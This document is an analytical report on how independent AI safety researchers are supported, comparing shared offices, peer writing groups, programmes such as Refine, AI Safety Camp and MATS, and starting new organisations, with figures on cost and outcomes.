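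Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offer grants, office space and computing in San Francisco and Berlin, and individuals can apply for any or all of these. Grants are typically $30,000 to $100,000. Foresight strongly prefers people who will work in the building regularly or spend dedicated periods there, and considers requests for money alone only in exceptional cases. Its current call covers computing that people own themselves, ways for people and AI systems to coordinate, and AI-driven science. Foresight favours projects that use AI as the main tool, so a theorist like John Wentworth would probably not fit.

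| Office | Regular users | What an individual pays | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcone Offices | About 100 | Mostly nothing | August 2021 to March 2023 |
| FAR Labs | Over 40 | Nothing for four weeks, then fees that cover costs | Open since March 2023 |
| Constellation | Over 100 | Nothing for visiting fellows | Open |
| Mox | 150 members | From $800 a month each in a four-person private office | Open |
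| LISA | No total given | Nothing for some short visits, then a rate that depends on circumstances | Open since September 2023 |
| CEEALAR | About 20 | £0 to £900 a month, with room and food | Founded in 2018, short of money |
| Belgrade | One on most days in 2024 | €150 a month, with subsidies available | Opened in October 2023, seeking money in 2024 |
| Foresight nodes | No total given | Desk available with or without a grant | Applications closed on 31 October 2026, with answers due about three months later |

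### Why Lightcone closed its offices

In January 2023 Habryka and a colleague told the offices' users why they were closing them. Habryka had assumed that the people around him were roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems, so that helping them all was useful. His main reason for closing the offices was that he now doubted this, which had little to do with whether offices work. He had doubted it for a while, and the collapse of FTX, whose founders had helped to fund Lightcone, made him doubt it much more. He suspected, for example, that some alignment research had made AI products easier to sell and so drawn more investment into an AI race. If he was right, an office that made such researchers more productive was doing harm.

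Other reasons concerned the offices themselves. Habryka's colleague saw few new projects come out of them, except between people who already had a long history together. People didn't invest much in one another, and he wasn't sure why. He also found it hard to experiment with the offices, because the team had mostly promised to provide a basic service and keep out of the way.

Habryka worried that the offices had strengthened a social hierarchy. He felt strong pressure to exclude interesting people who were slightly awkward, gave in to it, and later called this "probably a terrible mistake". Even he had become anxious about being left out of some inner circle. Several researchers had told him they thought more clearly after getting away from Berkeley or the core of the community, though he didn't know whether their work had improved. He also admitted that some of his unhappiness might be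 nostalgia for a smaller, less professional community.

Before the closure, the colleague interviewed the heads of three resident organisations and 13 other users. He learned of benefits he hadn't known about and came away more hopeful about building something similar. One idea he liked was a continuous series of events and workshops, with perhaps a small office for independent alignment researchers.

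Lightcone later opened Lighthaven, a Berkeley venue that mainly hosts events and programmes. It has between 10 and 20 permanent residents, including Lightcone's own staff. The team charges for most things there because it found that people are less sycophantic towards a host they are paying. Lightcone still thinks physical space matters, but it is much choosier about whom it supports.

These were one team's impressions, written soon after a scandal that had shaken its whole community. The complaint about collaboration is the most relevant to lone researchers, who would want an office largely to meet new collaborators.

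### What the offices report about their results

CEEALAR reports that its residents were 106% more productive than they would otherwise have been, and that 89% consider it more valuable than EA Global, the effective altruism movement's main conference. It doesn't explain how it measured either. If the productivity figure comes from a survey, residents had to guess how much they would have done elsewhere, and those who had a poor stay may have been less likely to answer.

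The first figure could still be roughly right even if working alongside others doesn't help. Someone who gives up a half-time job because CEEALAR pays for their room could easily do twice as much research, and a stipend of the same value might have the same effect at home.

CEEALAR's best concrete example is ML4Good, which runs short training courses in AI safety. The organisers of its British course met at the hotel, and one of them later co-founded ML4Good as an organisation. People who run shared offices hope for chance meetings like this, but one case can't show how often they happen.

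LISA's *Testimonials Member Organisations* contains five accounts, all from organisations or training programmes. Marius Hobbhahn credited the office with several research collaborations for Apollo. Leap Labs met its first full-time research employee there. BlueDot Impact found extra teachers at the last minute for a workshop with the British government. These benefits seem real, but four of the five writers sit on LISA's advisory board, and none of the five was working alone.

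Fox and colleagues also report that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the British government's AI Safety Institute had hired people from LISA. But LISA mostly admits people who already have a good record, so employers might have hired many of them anyway.

The Belgrade office had a more modest record after ten months. One regular user was in the hiring process at a research organisation, and another had gone on to a fellowship after about two months at the office. Its founder, Dušan Nešić, said the office was underused. He also found that academics and politicians took him more seriously once he had a physical office to offer, which helps the local field but not necessarily the researchers who work there.

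CEEALAR plans to follow up with its former residents after 6, 12 and 24 months. That would show what became of them but not what the hotel contributed. It could learn more by also following applicants it nearly accepted, or by drawing lots for the last few places whenever it has too many suitable applicants.

### Evidence from software engineers

The strongest evidence about sitting near colleagues comes from outside the field. In *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (2026), Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais studied software engineers at a large American online retailer, where colleagues must review each change to the main code before it goes live. Between August 2019 and December 2020, 1,055 engineers made 29,809 changes and received 174,014 comments on them.

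Before the pandemic, some teams sat together in one building, while others were split between two buildings ten minutes' walk apart, often only because there was no free desk near the team when someone joined. When the firm closed its offices in 2020, the teams that had sat together lost more contact. Emanuel and colleagues could therefore estimate the effect of proximity by comparing how much feedback changed in the two kinds of team.

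While the offices were open, engineers who sat with their whole team received 1.92 (23.9%) more comments per change than those on split teams. After the offices closed, the gap shrank to 0.57 comments (7.1%). An estimate that controls for fixed differences between individual engineers shows that losing proximity reduced the comments received by engineers who had sat with their whole team by 1.47 per change (18.3%). The lost comments were disproportionately useful ones, according to a model that Emanuel and colleagues had trained on ratings by outside engineers.

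Engineers on teams split between the two buildings, a short walk apart, received no more feedback than those whose teammates were in other parts of the country. Having one distant teammate also reduced feedback by 14.5% among those who still sat together, probably because the whole team then met online.

Sitting near teammates increased feedback most for newer and younger engineers, and had no detectable effect on feedback to those who were neither. After the firm told staff to come in three days a week, engineers whose teams were in the same office became 1.4 percentage points less likely to introduce a serious bug than those on scattered teams. Across the firm, 3.5% of changes had a serious bug. But experienced engineers wrote less code when they sat near their team, because helping others takes time.

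Many people on a first grant resemble the engineers who gained most. But those engineers shared a manager and projects, and somebody had to review their code, while two strangers in a coworking space have none of this in common. Feedback from engineers on other teams didn't change, but this doesn't show that sitting near strangers is useless, because the closure affected everyone's distance from other teams in much the same way. The study didn't measure what a shared office offers a lone researcher. It gives more support to taking a desk beside a collaborator than to taking one in a building full of interesting people.

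The time experienced engineers lose by helping juniors may also help explain why the Lightcone Offices produced few new collaborations. A firm can decide that training juniors is worth some of its senior engineers' time, but senior researchers who help strangers in a shared office usually take that time from their own projects.

### Cost

The cost of Lightcone's desks for 100 people would have paid 23 more researchers $5,000 a month each to work at home. If they were as good as the others, the desks were worth buying only if they raised output by more than 23%. The true threshold is somewhat lower because the offices also provided meals that people would otherwise have bought themselves. At the Belgrade price of €150 a month, a desk needs to raise output by only about 3%.

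The Belgrade office was cheap, but with one person there on most days, it offered little beyond a place to work. Austin Chen, who put money into it through Manifund, worried that small grants would keep it open without ever making it big enough to be valuable as a meeting place. Nešić agreed, and said he lacked the money to pay someone to promote it.

CEEALAR's £625 a month is less than a sixth of a $5,000 stipend and covers a place to live. For someone with savings or a small outside income, it may be the cheapest way to keep working on a long project. The cost will rise if CEEALAR carries out its plans, since its £270,000 budget for 2026, which includes new programmes and expansion, comes to £1,125 a month for each of 20 residents.

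### Expensive cities and visas

Most of the offices are in or near San Francisco, where rents are high and many foreigners can't stay for long. The argument for concentrating there is that an office becomes more useful as more people in the field work nearby. Chen was unsure whether to start new hubs or build up a few existing ones, but backed Belgrade as a cheap experiment. Nešić didn't want many hubs, and said he wouldn't have started one without some existing interest and very low rent.

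Fox and colleagues argue that London has most of the same advantages. It was the only city outside the San Francisco Bay Area with offices of all the major AI companies, and many people there were willing to work on AI safety but couldn't or wouldn't move to California because of visas, partners or family. British immigration rules were also easier for researchers.

Britain is still hard for some people to enter. Nešić said that a British visa took him at least three months unless he paid about £250 extra. Serbia lets citizens of Western countries stay for three months in every six without a visa. Russian and Chinese citizens can stay indefinitely if they cross the border once a month, which takes about three hours and costs €25. Some of the office's first visitors came because they had to spend time outside the EU or were waiting for an American visa. Nešić wants the office to be ready for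 emergencies, and thinks it could have given Russian and Ukrainian researchers somewhere to gather in 2022.

None of this would have helped Möhn, who didn't want to move. Someone in his position could make a short visit to a hub and stay in touch with people there by video call, but would miss most of the daily company.

### Thinking alike

Wentworth's case for independence depends on researchers bringing ideas that the rest of the field lacks. People who eat lunch together every day may come to share assumptions about which problems matter. Researchers described something like this when they told Habryka that they thought better away from Berkeley.

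LISA says it guards against groupthink by supporting a wide range of agendas, and expects some of them to fail. It also selects members partly for "cultural fit", which could encourage groupthink. Lighthaven holds large events with people from neighbouring communities, which its team thinks makes it less insular than the old offices.

Newcomers who haven't yet chosen a problem are probably in more danger of picking up whatever the people around them are doing than people with settled views are. Wentworth, for example, ran sessions at the Lightcone Offices on finding new framings, which Habryka's colleague named among the few cases of people really investing in others there. After the offices closed, Wentworth went on with his own agenda.

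### Who gets a desk

Admission rules tend to favour people who already have contacts. FAR Labs gives priority to organisations, LISA asks for a research record or a reference, and Constellation chooses its long-term users. Mox offers free visits twice a month to members of partner organisations, which leaves out local researchers without such a membership. Someone from another London coworking space said most users there came as individuals, whereas LISA hosted organisations and training programmes.

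Offices select members carefully because a bad choice affects everyone in the room, and they favour organisations because each brings several members who pay reliably. Charging everyone, as Lighthaven mostly does, makes access depend less on whom the host likes, but it excludes people without money unless somebody subsidises them. LISA says it will consider researchers who can't pay.

CEEALAR is the clearest attempt to give independent researchers subsidised housing and time without a set programme, and it has had trouble persuading funders. In 2025 it asked whether it should run more structured fellowships. One supporter replied that the field already had plenty, and that the hotel was valuable because it trusted people who needed time without having to impress funders. CEEALAR answered that some residents drift without structure, and that funders find a three-month programme easier to assess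 than subsidised housing. It said it would also keep the open residencies, with regular check-ins and more access to mentors.

Researchers who can travel could use the free four-week visit to FAR Labs to find out whether an office helps them. They would learn more by bringing a draft or an unsolved problem and counting the people willing to work through it with them.

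## Do peer groups, mentors and host organisations replace supervision?

Researchers who go home after a short stay in an office can still meet others by video call. In *Looking for remote writing partners (for AI alignment research)* (2019), Richard Möhn, who was in Kagoshima, invited one to three other junior researchers to meet this way every week, review one another's drafts and keep one another disciplined. In a group like this, the researcher still makes every decision. Programmes that lend a mentor or a team make some of those decisions, and an employer can make most of them.

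### Peer groups

Möhn's Remote AI Alignment Writing Group allowed 15 minutes per member on its weekly call, so when it had four members, each spent 15 minutes on their own work and 45 on other people's. They mostly explained parts of their research to one another. Möhn thought this was good practice, and that it was better to find gaps in one's understanding among friends than in public.

The group soon shrank to two members, who worked on different subjects. In *Interviews on Improving the AI Safety Pipeline*, Möhn said he was unsure how much the group had helped, because he left the field before it could become useful. Another interviewee, Logan, gathered people to work on one concrete project at a time and had completed two. People who share a project have more reason to turn up and to read one another's work closely, as the software engineers who sat together did. Adam Shimi also ran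 a weekly call for people in AI safety, which he considered both a success and a failure because people came every week, but fewer than he had hoped.

Other groups mainly help people to sit down and work. *Join my AI Safety Writing Group* advertised a two-hour call in 2026, with an hour of quiet writing followed by an hour of sharing and feedback. *Join ASAP* invited people to join accountability groups, and said that those already working in AI safety would probably gain slightly less. Both are invitations and report no results. The format suits someone who procrastinates, but it doesn't require anyone who can judge whether the project is good.

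Jay Bailey got more from his peers during the upskilling grant he held before he first joined MATS. He had worked as a software engineer for three and a half years and was halfway through an online machine learning course. The LTFF paid him 75% of what he was earning as a contractor, plus money for tutoring and computing. He took AGI Safety Fundamentals, a reading course with a discussion group, and usually read more than it required. He thought the discussions were key to forming his own view of which research agendas were most promising, but he called this judgement an intuition because he couldn't know what he would have learned without the group.

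His explanation is plausible. People who have to state a view aloud must first decide what they think, and others can then question the weak parts. Evan Hubinger said something similar about mentoring. He thought newcomers need a working model of AI safety, which they can't get from reading alone because they have to be able to probe it.

But Bailey also had expert help. AI Safety Support helped him write his study plan, and people at the labs he wanted to join helped him refine it. He had expected to need a whole linear algebra course before touching any machine learning code, but found he was far from right. Tutors taught him mathematics and machine learning, and he considered tutoring cheap compared with replacing a professional's salary. He worked about 20 hours a week instead of the 25 he had planned, and had his MATS place after five months.

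Once there, he got little done. His account is good evidence that a discussion group and tutors can help someone learn what is already known in a field, but much weaker evidence about whether they help with original research.

### Refine

One person interviewed about the AI safety pipeline described a dilemma in advising newcomers. If an established researcher tells a newcomer what to work on, the field loses the chance of a new idea from that person, but most newcomers who are told to think for themselves come up with fairly unsurprising ideas.

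Shimi ran the Refine programme from August to October 2022 at Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, with money from the LTFF. He wanted more independent researchers with their own agendas, like Wentworth, Kosoy and Byrnes. Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) attributed the shortage partly to feedback and mentoring that centred on a few existing directions. Refine's five participants spent two weeks studying, then ten weeks proposing ideas, getting feedback and writing.

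Shimi reported in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* that none of the five participants had met the programme's goal. Two were pursuing their own ideas, but these weren't radically different from established approaches. One was still working out an agenda, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one felt they needed to learn more before working on alignment.

He thought he had made mistakes at every stage. He advertised on websites and chat servers for effective altruists and rationalists, so he got a fairly uniform group and had no chance of finding a linguist or a sociologist. He thought independent researchers need to want to start at once, tolerate the emotional and material difficulties, generate their own ideas, and learn from mistakes. Most participants did well on these requirements, but each had at least one to improve. He also thought he should have taught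 more at the start, with explicit exercises, an overview of existing research and an early effort to find flaws in participants' theories.

The organiser of a programme for independent thinkers concluded that it needed more structure. This is compatible with the programme's purpose, since a teacher can show people how to examine a problem without choosing the problem for them.

The score is weaker evidence than it looks. If each participant had a 20% chance of developing a radically new agenda, a group of five would produce none about a third of the time. Three months is also short, given that Byrnes blogged for about a year before he applied for a grant. Shimi was also writing only a few weeks after the programme ended. The participants published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, and they all told Shimi that Refine had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done.

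Shimi decided not to run it again because MATS was growing and he had come to doubt the goal. He thought that training other people to find new directions put off the question of what would solve alignment, and he preferred to work on that question himself. More recently, AFFINE held an intensive retreat at which participants tutored one another and looked for new framings of the problem. Its organisers wrote about it a month later, when it was too early to know whether anyone had left with an agenda.

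### AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp puts newcomers into project teams, usually with a mentor. At first, participants thought up projects and asked for mentors, who often weren't very interested, and few of them came back for another camp. The organisers therefore planned to have mentors propose the projects, which gave participants less freedom but made them more likely to get a mentor who cared about the result. A shortage of mentors still limits the camp, and one former participant wrote in the discussion of *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* that the camp tries to work without established mentors. At the time, the camp had 130 participants in 26 projects and its organisers were running out of money.

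Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, commissioned by the camp's organisers, is the most careful attempt to measure what a programme like this achieves. Arb looked up 101 people from three online camps. Not counting their camp project, 21 of them had published something on AI or AI safety since the camp but nothing before it. Eight of those 21 had no earlier research experience in AI or a related field.

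In a separate survey, 4 of 24 respondents said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. If none of the non-respondents would have said so, the rate is 4 in 249, or 1.6%. Arb estimated the rate at 5% to 10%, with 70% confidence.

The organisers proposed to spend $60,000 to $300,000 a year on about 100 people, or $600 to $3,000 each. Arb's main estimate of the cost per additional researcher was $12,000 to $30,000, but combining the extremes of its assumptions gives $6,000 to $60,000. For comparison, Arb calculated that LTFF upskilling grants paid an average of $53,000 a year.

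Arb's comparison favours the grants in one way, because Arb assumed that every grantee becomes a researcher and wouldn't have done so otherwise. But it is unfair to them in another, because a grant covers living costs. Möhn missed the camp for lack of a grant. Arb also didn't judge the quality of anyone's research, and some of the 8 might have entered the field anyway.

For people who go on to work alone, the main benefit may be the contacts. The median respondent had interacted with five other participants since the camp. Teams that continued their projects raised a total of about $600,000, with a median first grant of $20,000. Funders shouldn't read too much into someone's performance at the camp, though. JJ Hepburn of AI Safety Support warned that people often join projects that had no chance of succeeding, or find that they are the only good person on the team.

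### MATS and its extension

MATS fellows get at least an hour a week with a mentor, according to MATS's *Summer 2025*. They also have a research manager, who checks in regularly, comments on plans and helps when a project stalls. In the winter of 2023–24, MATS found that 38% of fellows considered mentorship the most valuable part of the programme, and that 24% might otherwise have done independent research without a mentor.

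The 2024 MATS extension, for which fellows found their own money, resembled a small grant with some supervision. Applicants also needed a mentor's endorsement and a good research plan. MATS accepted 72% of them, and 45% of those accepted worked remotely. Fellows had less of their mentors' time than in the main programme and found their research managers more helpful. Some still had trouble with motivation and productivity.

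MATS now pays for the extension itself. More than 80% of fellows get one, lasting 6 to 12 months, with $7,680 a month as a stipend and $8,000 a month for computing (MATS, 2026). That comes to about $94,000 to $188,000 per person. Fellows spend about 60% of their time at MATS in the extension, when the programme expects them to work with "high autonomy". Much of the independent research that the LTFF used to fund separately can therefore happen inside MATS, with somebody checking on it.

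MATS, a mentorship programme, rejects most applicants. In the discussion of *AI safety undervalues founders*, a MATS leader said it accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) had a far higher acceptance rate when it had more money.

In the same discussion, a critic claimed that half of recent fellows couldn't really explain why AI might threaten human survival. The MATS leader disagreed, saying that measures of technical ability had risen steadily, but agreed that mentors increasingly want people who can carry out machine learning research and care less about their knowledge of AI safety strategy. This suits fellows who will join a team, but those who go on to work alone have to choose their own problems. AI agents can already do much of the work of carrying out research, so the MATS leader expected mentors to start valuing strategic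 knowledge more.

A mentor can also give a fellow a reference afterwards. In the 2025 alumni survey, 32 people credited MATS with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their CV, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. An upskilling grant spent at home may improve someone's skills just as much, but it doesn't provide a mentor who can give a reference.

### Organisations in place of solo work

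Some people think the remedy is fewer lone researchers. Marius Hobbhahn, who had recently founded Apollo Research, made this argument in *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023), calling independent research a temporary solution for a small group. He wrote that hardly anyone with a family or an established career would take the risk, that in his experience women were less willing than men, and that most people were happier and more productive in a team.

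Hobbhahn said that Apollo's hiring round had attracted enough good applicants to staff a handful of new organisations. He guessed that the field had twice as many capable people as places, counting only those who could contribute within a month, and 20 times as many if he included those who would need up to half a year and decent mentoring. He had no solid method for these guesses and said he was biased.

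He suggested that funders offer groups of up to five people a starter package of $100,000 to $300,000 per person for a year, covering salaries, computing and an office. A full group would cost $500,000 to $1.5 million, equivalent to 13 to 40 LTFF grants at the 2022–23 average. He thought little would be lost if more than half of these organisations failed, because their staff could move to other organisations and many would not otherwise have found safety work.

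Nathan Helm-Burger replied that he was "sick of trying to work entirely on my own". He had led a machine learning team, then spent about a year and a half on independent alignment research, partly funded by a small LTFF grant. Many organisations had rejected him, and he was considering a part-time job outside the field just to have colleagues. He later added that Hobbhahn's post had led him to a good position. His case supports Hobbhahn's point about colleagues, though he found them by taking an open position.

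Funders were more cautious about new organisations. Ajeya Cotra, then the only person at Open Philanthropy who worked mainly on technical safety grants, wrote that the foundation had a higher bar for paying someone to start an organisation than for paying the same person to change career. New organisations, especially those with young founders, often brought complications that other grants didn't. An LTFF manager expected that even with twice the donations, the fund would probably support more independent researchers before backing most new organisations.

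Senior people are also scarce, as the FAR AI researcher who wanted more jobs for juniors pointed out. Hobbhahn answered that people learn to lead by leading. He knew many people without experience who he thought could run a group of three to ten. He said a new group could spend its first year replicating or extending other people's work.

That answer makes new organisations easier to staff but also more likely to work on existing agendas. One critic asked where Hobbhahn had left time to understand the problem more deeply and develop new approaches. The critic thought that, by default, new organisations would do work that was already popular, because it is easier to explain to funders. Six months of funding to find a new approach would also push a group towards safe choices, because it might have to close if a risky one took longer. The critic thought two years was a more realistic minimum.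 Lone researchers on six-month grants face the same pressure, so forming an organisation doesn't ease it.

Another model is an organisation that houses researchers and leaves them to their own projects. Hubinger suggested creating one without a comprehensive research agenda, because an agenda limits how far an organisation can grow. The founder of one host organisation said that getting people to fill in progress reports was often "a bit of a battle", and had started weekly meetings at which everyone wrote down what they were working on. These meetings are a modest form of supervision, though they are more useful for tracking what people are working on than for judging whether the work is worthwhile.

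### Coordinal Research

Starting an organisation doesn't give the founder a supervisor, though it may give employees one. One example is Coordinal Research, which tried to build a platform for automated safety research. Its founder finished MATS in the autumn of 2024, left a machine learning job and joined an incubator run by Catalyze Impact. Catalyze Impact's *AI Safety Incubation Program* offers advisers, introductions to funders and a chance for potential co-founders to test how well they work together.

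The founder and a co-founder, Jacques, spent much of the first half of 2025 on grant applications, none of which succeeded. In April, someone they knew through a coworking space put them back in touch with a funder who had earlier turned them down, and this time the funder invested $125,000. The founder found that more than half of a sum like that goes on computing and contractors. That would leave less than $62,500 for the two of them, or at most about $5,200 each per month over six months. Möhn settled on about the same amount in Kagoshima, but the two founders were paying San Francisco Bay Area prices.

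The co-founders split in October. The founder started again with someone else in November, but they parted in January 2026. A last effort raised the system's average score on RE-Bench, a test of AI agents on research engineering tasks, from 0.547 to 1.624 in a month, for about $30,000 in computing. But a friend who tried the app couldn't work out how to use it. In April, Coefficient Giving declined to fund a $1 million budget, citing too little research experience, and the founder wound the project down.

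In hindsight, the founder thought they should have run the RE-Bench experiments six to ten months earlier and left the platform alone. They had rarely shown anyone their work because their standards were so high, and they had kept adding urgent tasks to their list. An incubator, an accelerator and two co-founders hadn't prevented this, and nobody had the authority to tell the founder to postpone the platform. People working alone on a grant get stuck in much the same way.

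Money and competition also mattered. Coordinal's founder concluded that a grant too small for the work may do net harm, because people keep trying without enough money to succeed. The founder wanted 6 to 12 months at a time without fundraising. AI companies released tools that did much of what Coordinal was building. The founder wondered whether it would have been better to work on independent funding with a loose affiliation somewhere than to start an organisation.

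One closure is little evidence of how often new organisations fail. MATS reports that 10% of its alumni have co-founded AI safety startups that are still active, but that figure excludes startups that have closed. More people will probably start organisations, since the Transformative AI Fund now emphasises founding them and MATS's *Autumn 2026* programme has a track for founders.

### The options compared

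| Option | Expert attention per week | Cost per person | Duration | Freedom | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote writing group | None, but 15 minutes of peers' time | Nothing | Open-ended | Complete | Fell from four members to two, and Möhn was unsure it helped |
| Upskilling grant with discussion group and tutors | Unknown | Stipend plus tutoring | Six months | High | Bailey's own account |
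| Refine | Unknown | Unknown | Three months | High | None of five met the target |
| AI Safety Camp | Depends on the project | $600 to $3,000 | Weeks to about three months | Limited by the team's project | Perhaps 5–10% became researchers because of it |
| MATS main programme | At least one hour | About $30,000, plus housing, meals and travel | 10 to 12 weeks | Moderate | Favourable surveys |
| MATS extension | Usually less than in the main programme | $94,000 to $188,000 | 6 to 12 months | High | In 2024, 15 of the 18 who replied were doing some safety work |
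| New organisation | Depends on the founders | $100,000 to $300,000 a year | One year at first | High for founders, lower for staff | Apollo has lasted, Coordinal closed |

None of these arrangements gives someone who can't get into MATS both the freedom of a small grant and a regular hour with an experienced researcher. In his early mentoring programme, Hubinger met 14 people for half an hour a week each, then kept half of them for an hour each, so both stages took seven hours a week. At an hour a week each, 40 grantees would fill one senior researcher's working week.

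Arb Research puts base pay for technical staff at private organisations at $200,000 to $300,000. At that rate, an hour of supervision a week would cost $2,500 to $3,750 per person over a six-month grant, about the price of a weekly coach, not counting preparation. Finding a senior researcher willing to take that time from their own work would be harder. AI Safety Camp had trouble keeping mentors when participants chose the projects, so grantees might have to give up some of their choice of project to get a supervisor.
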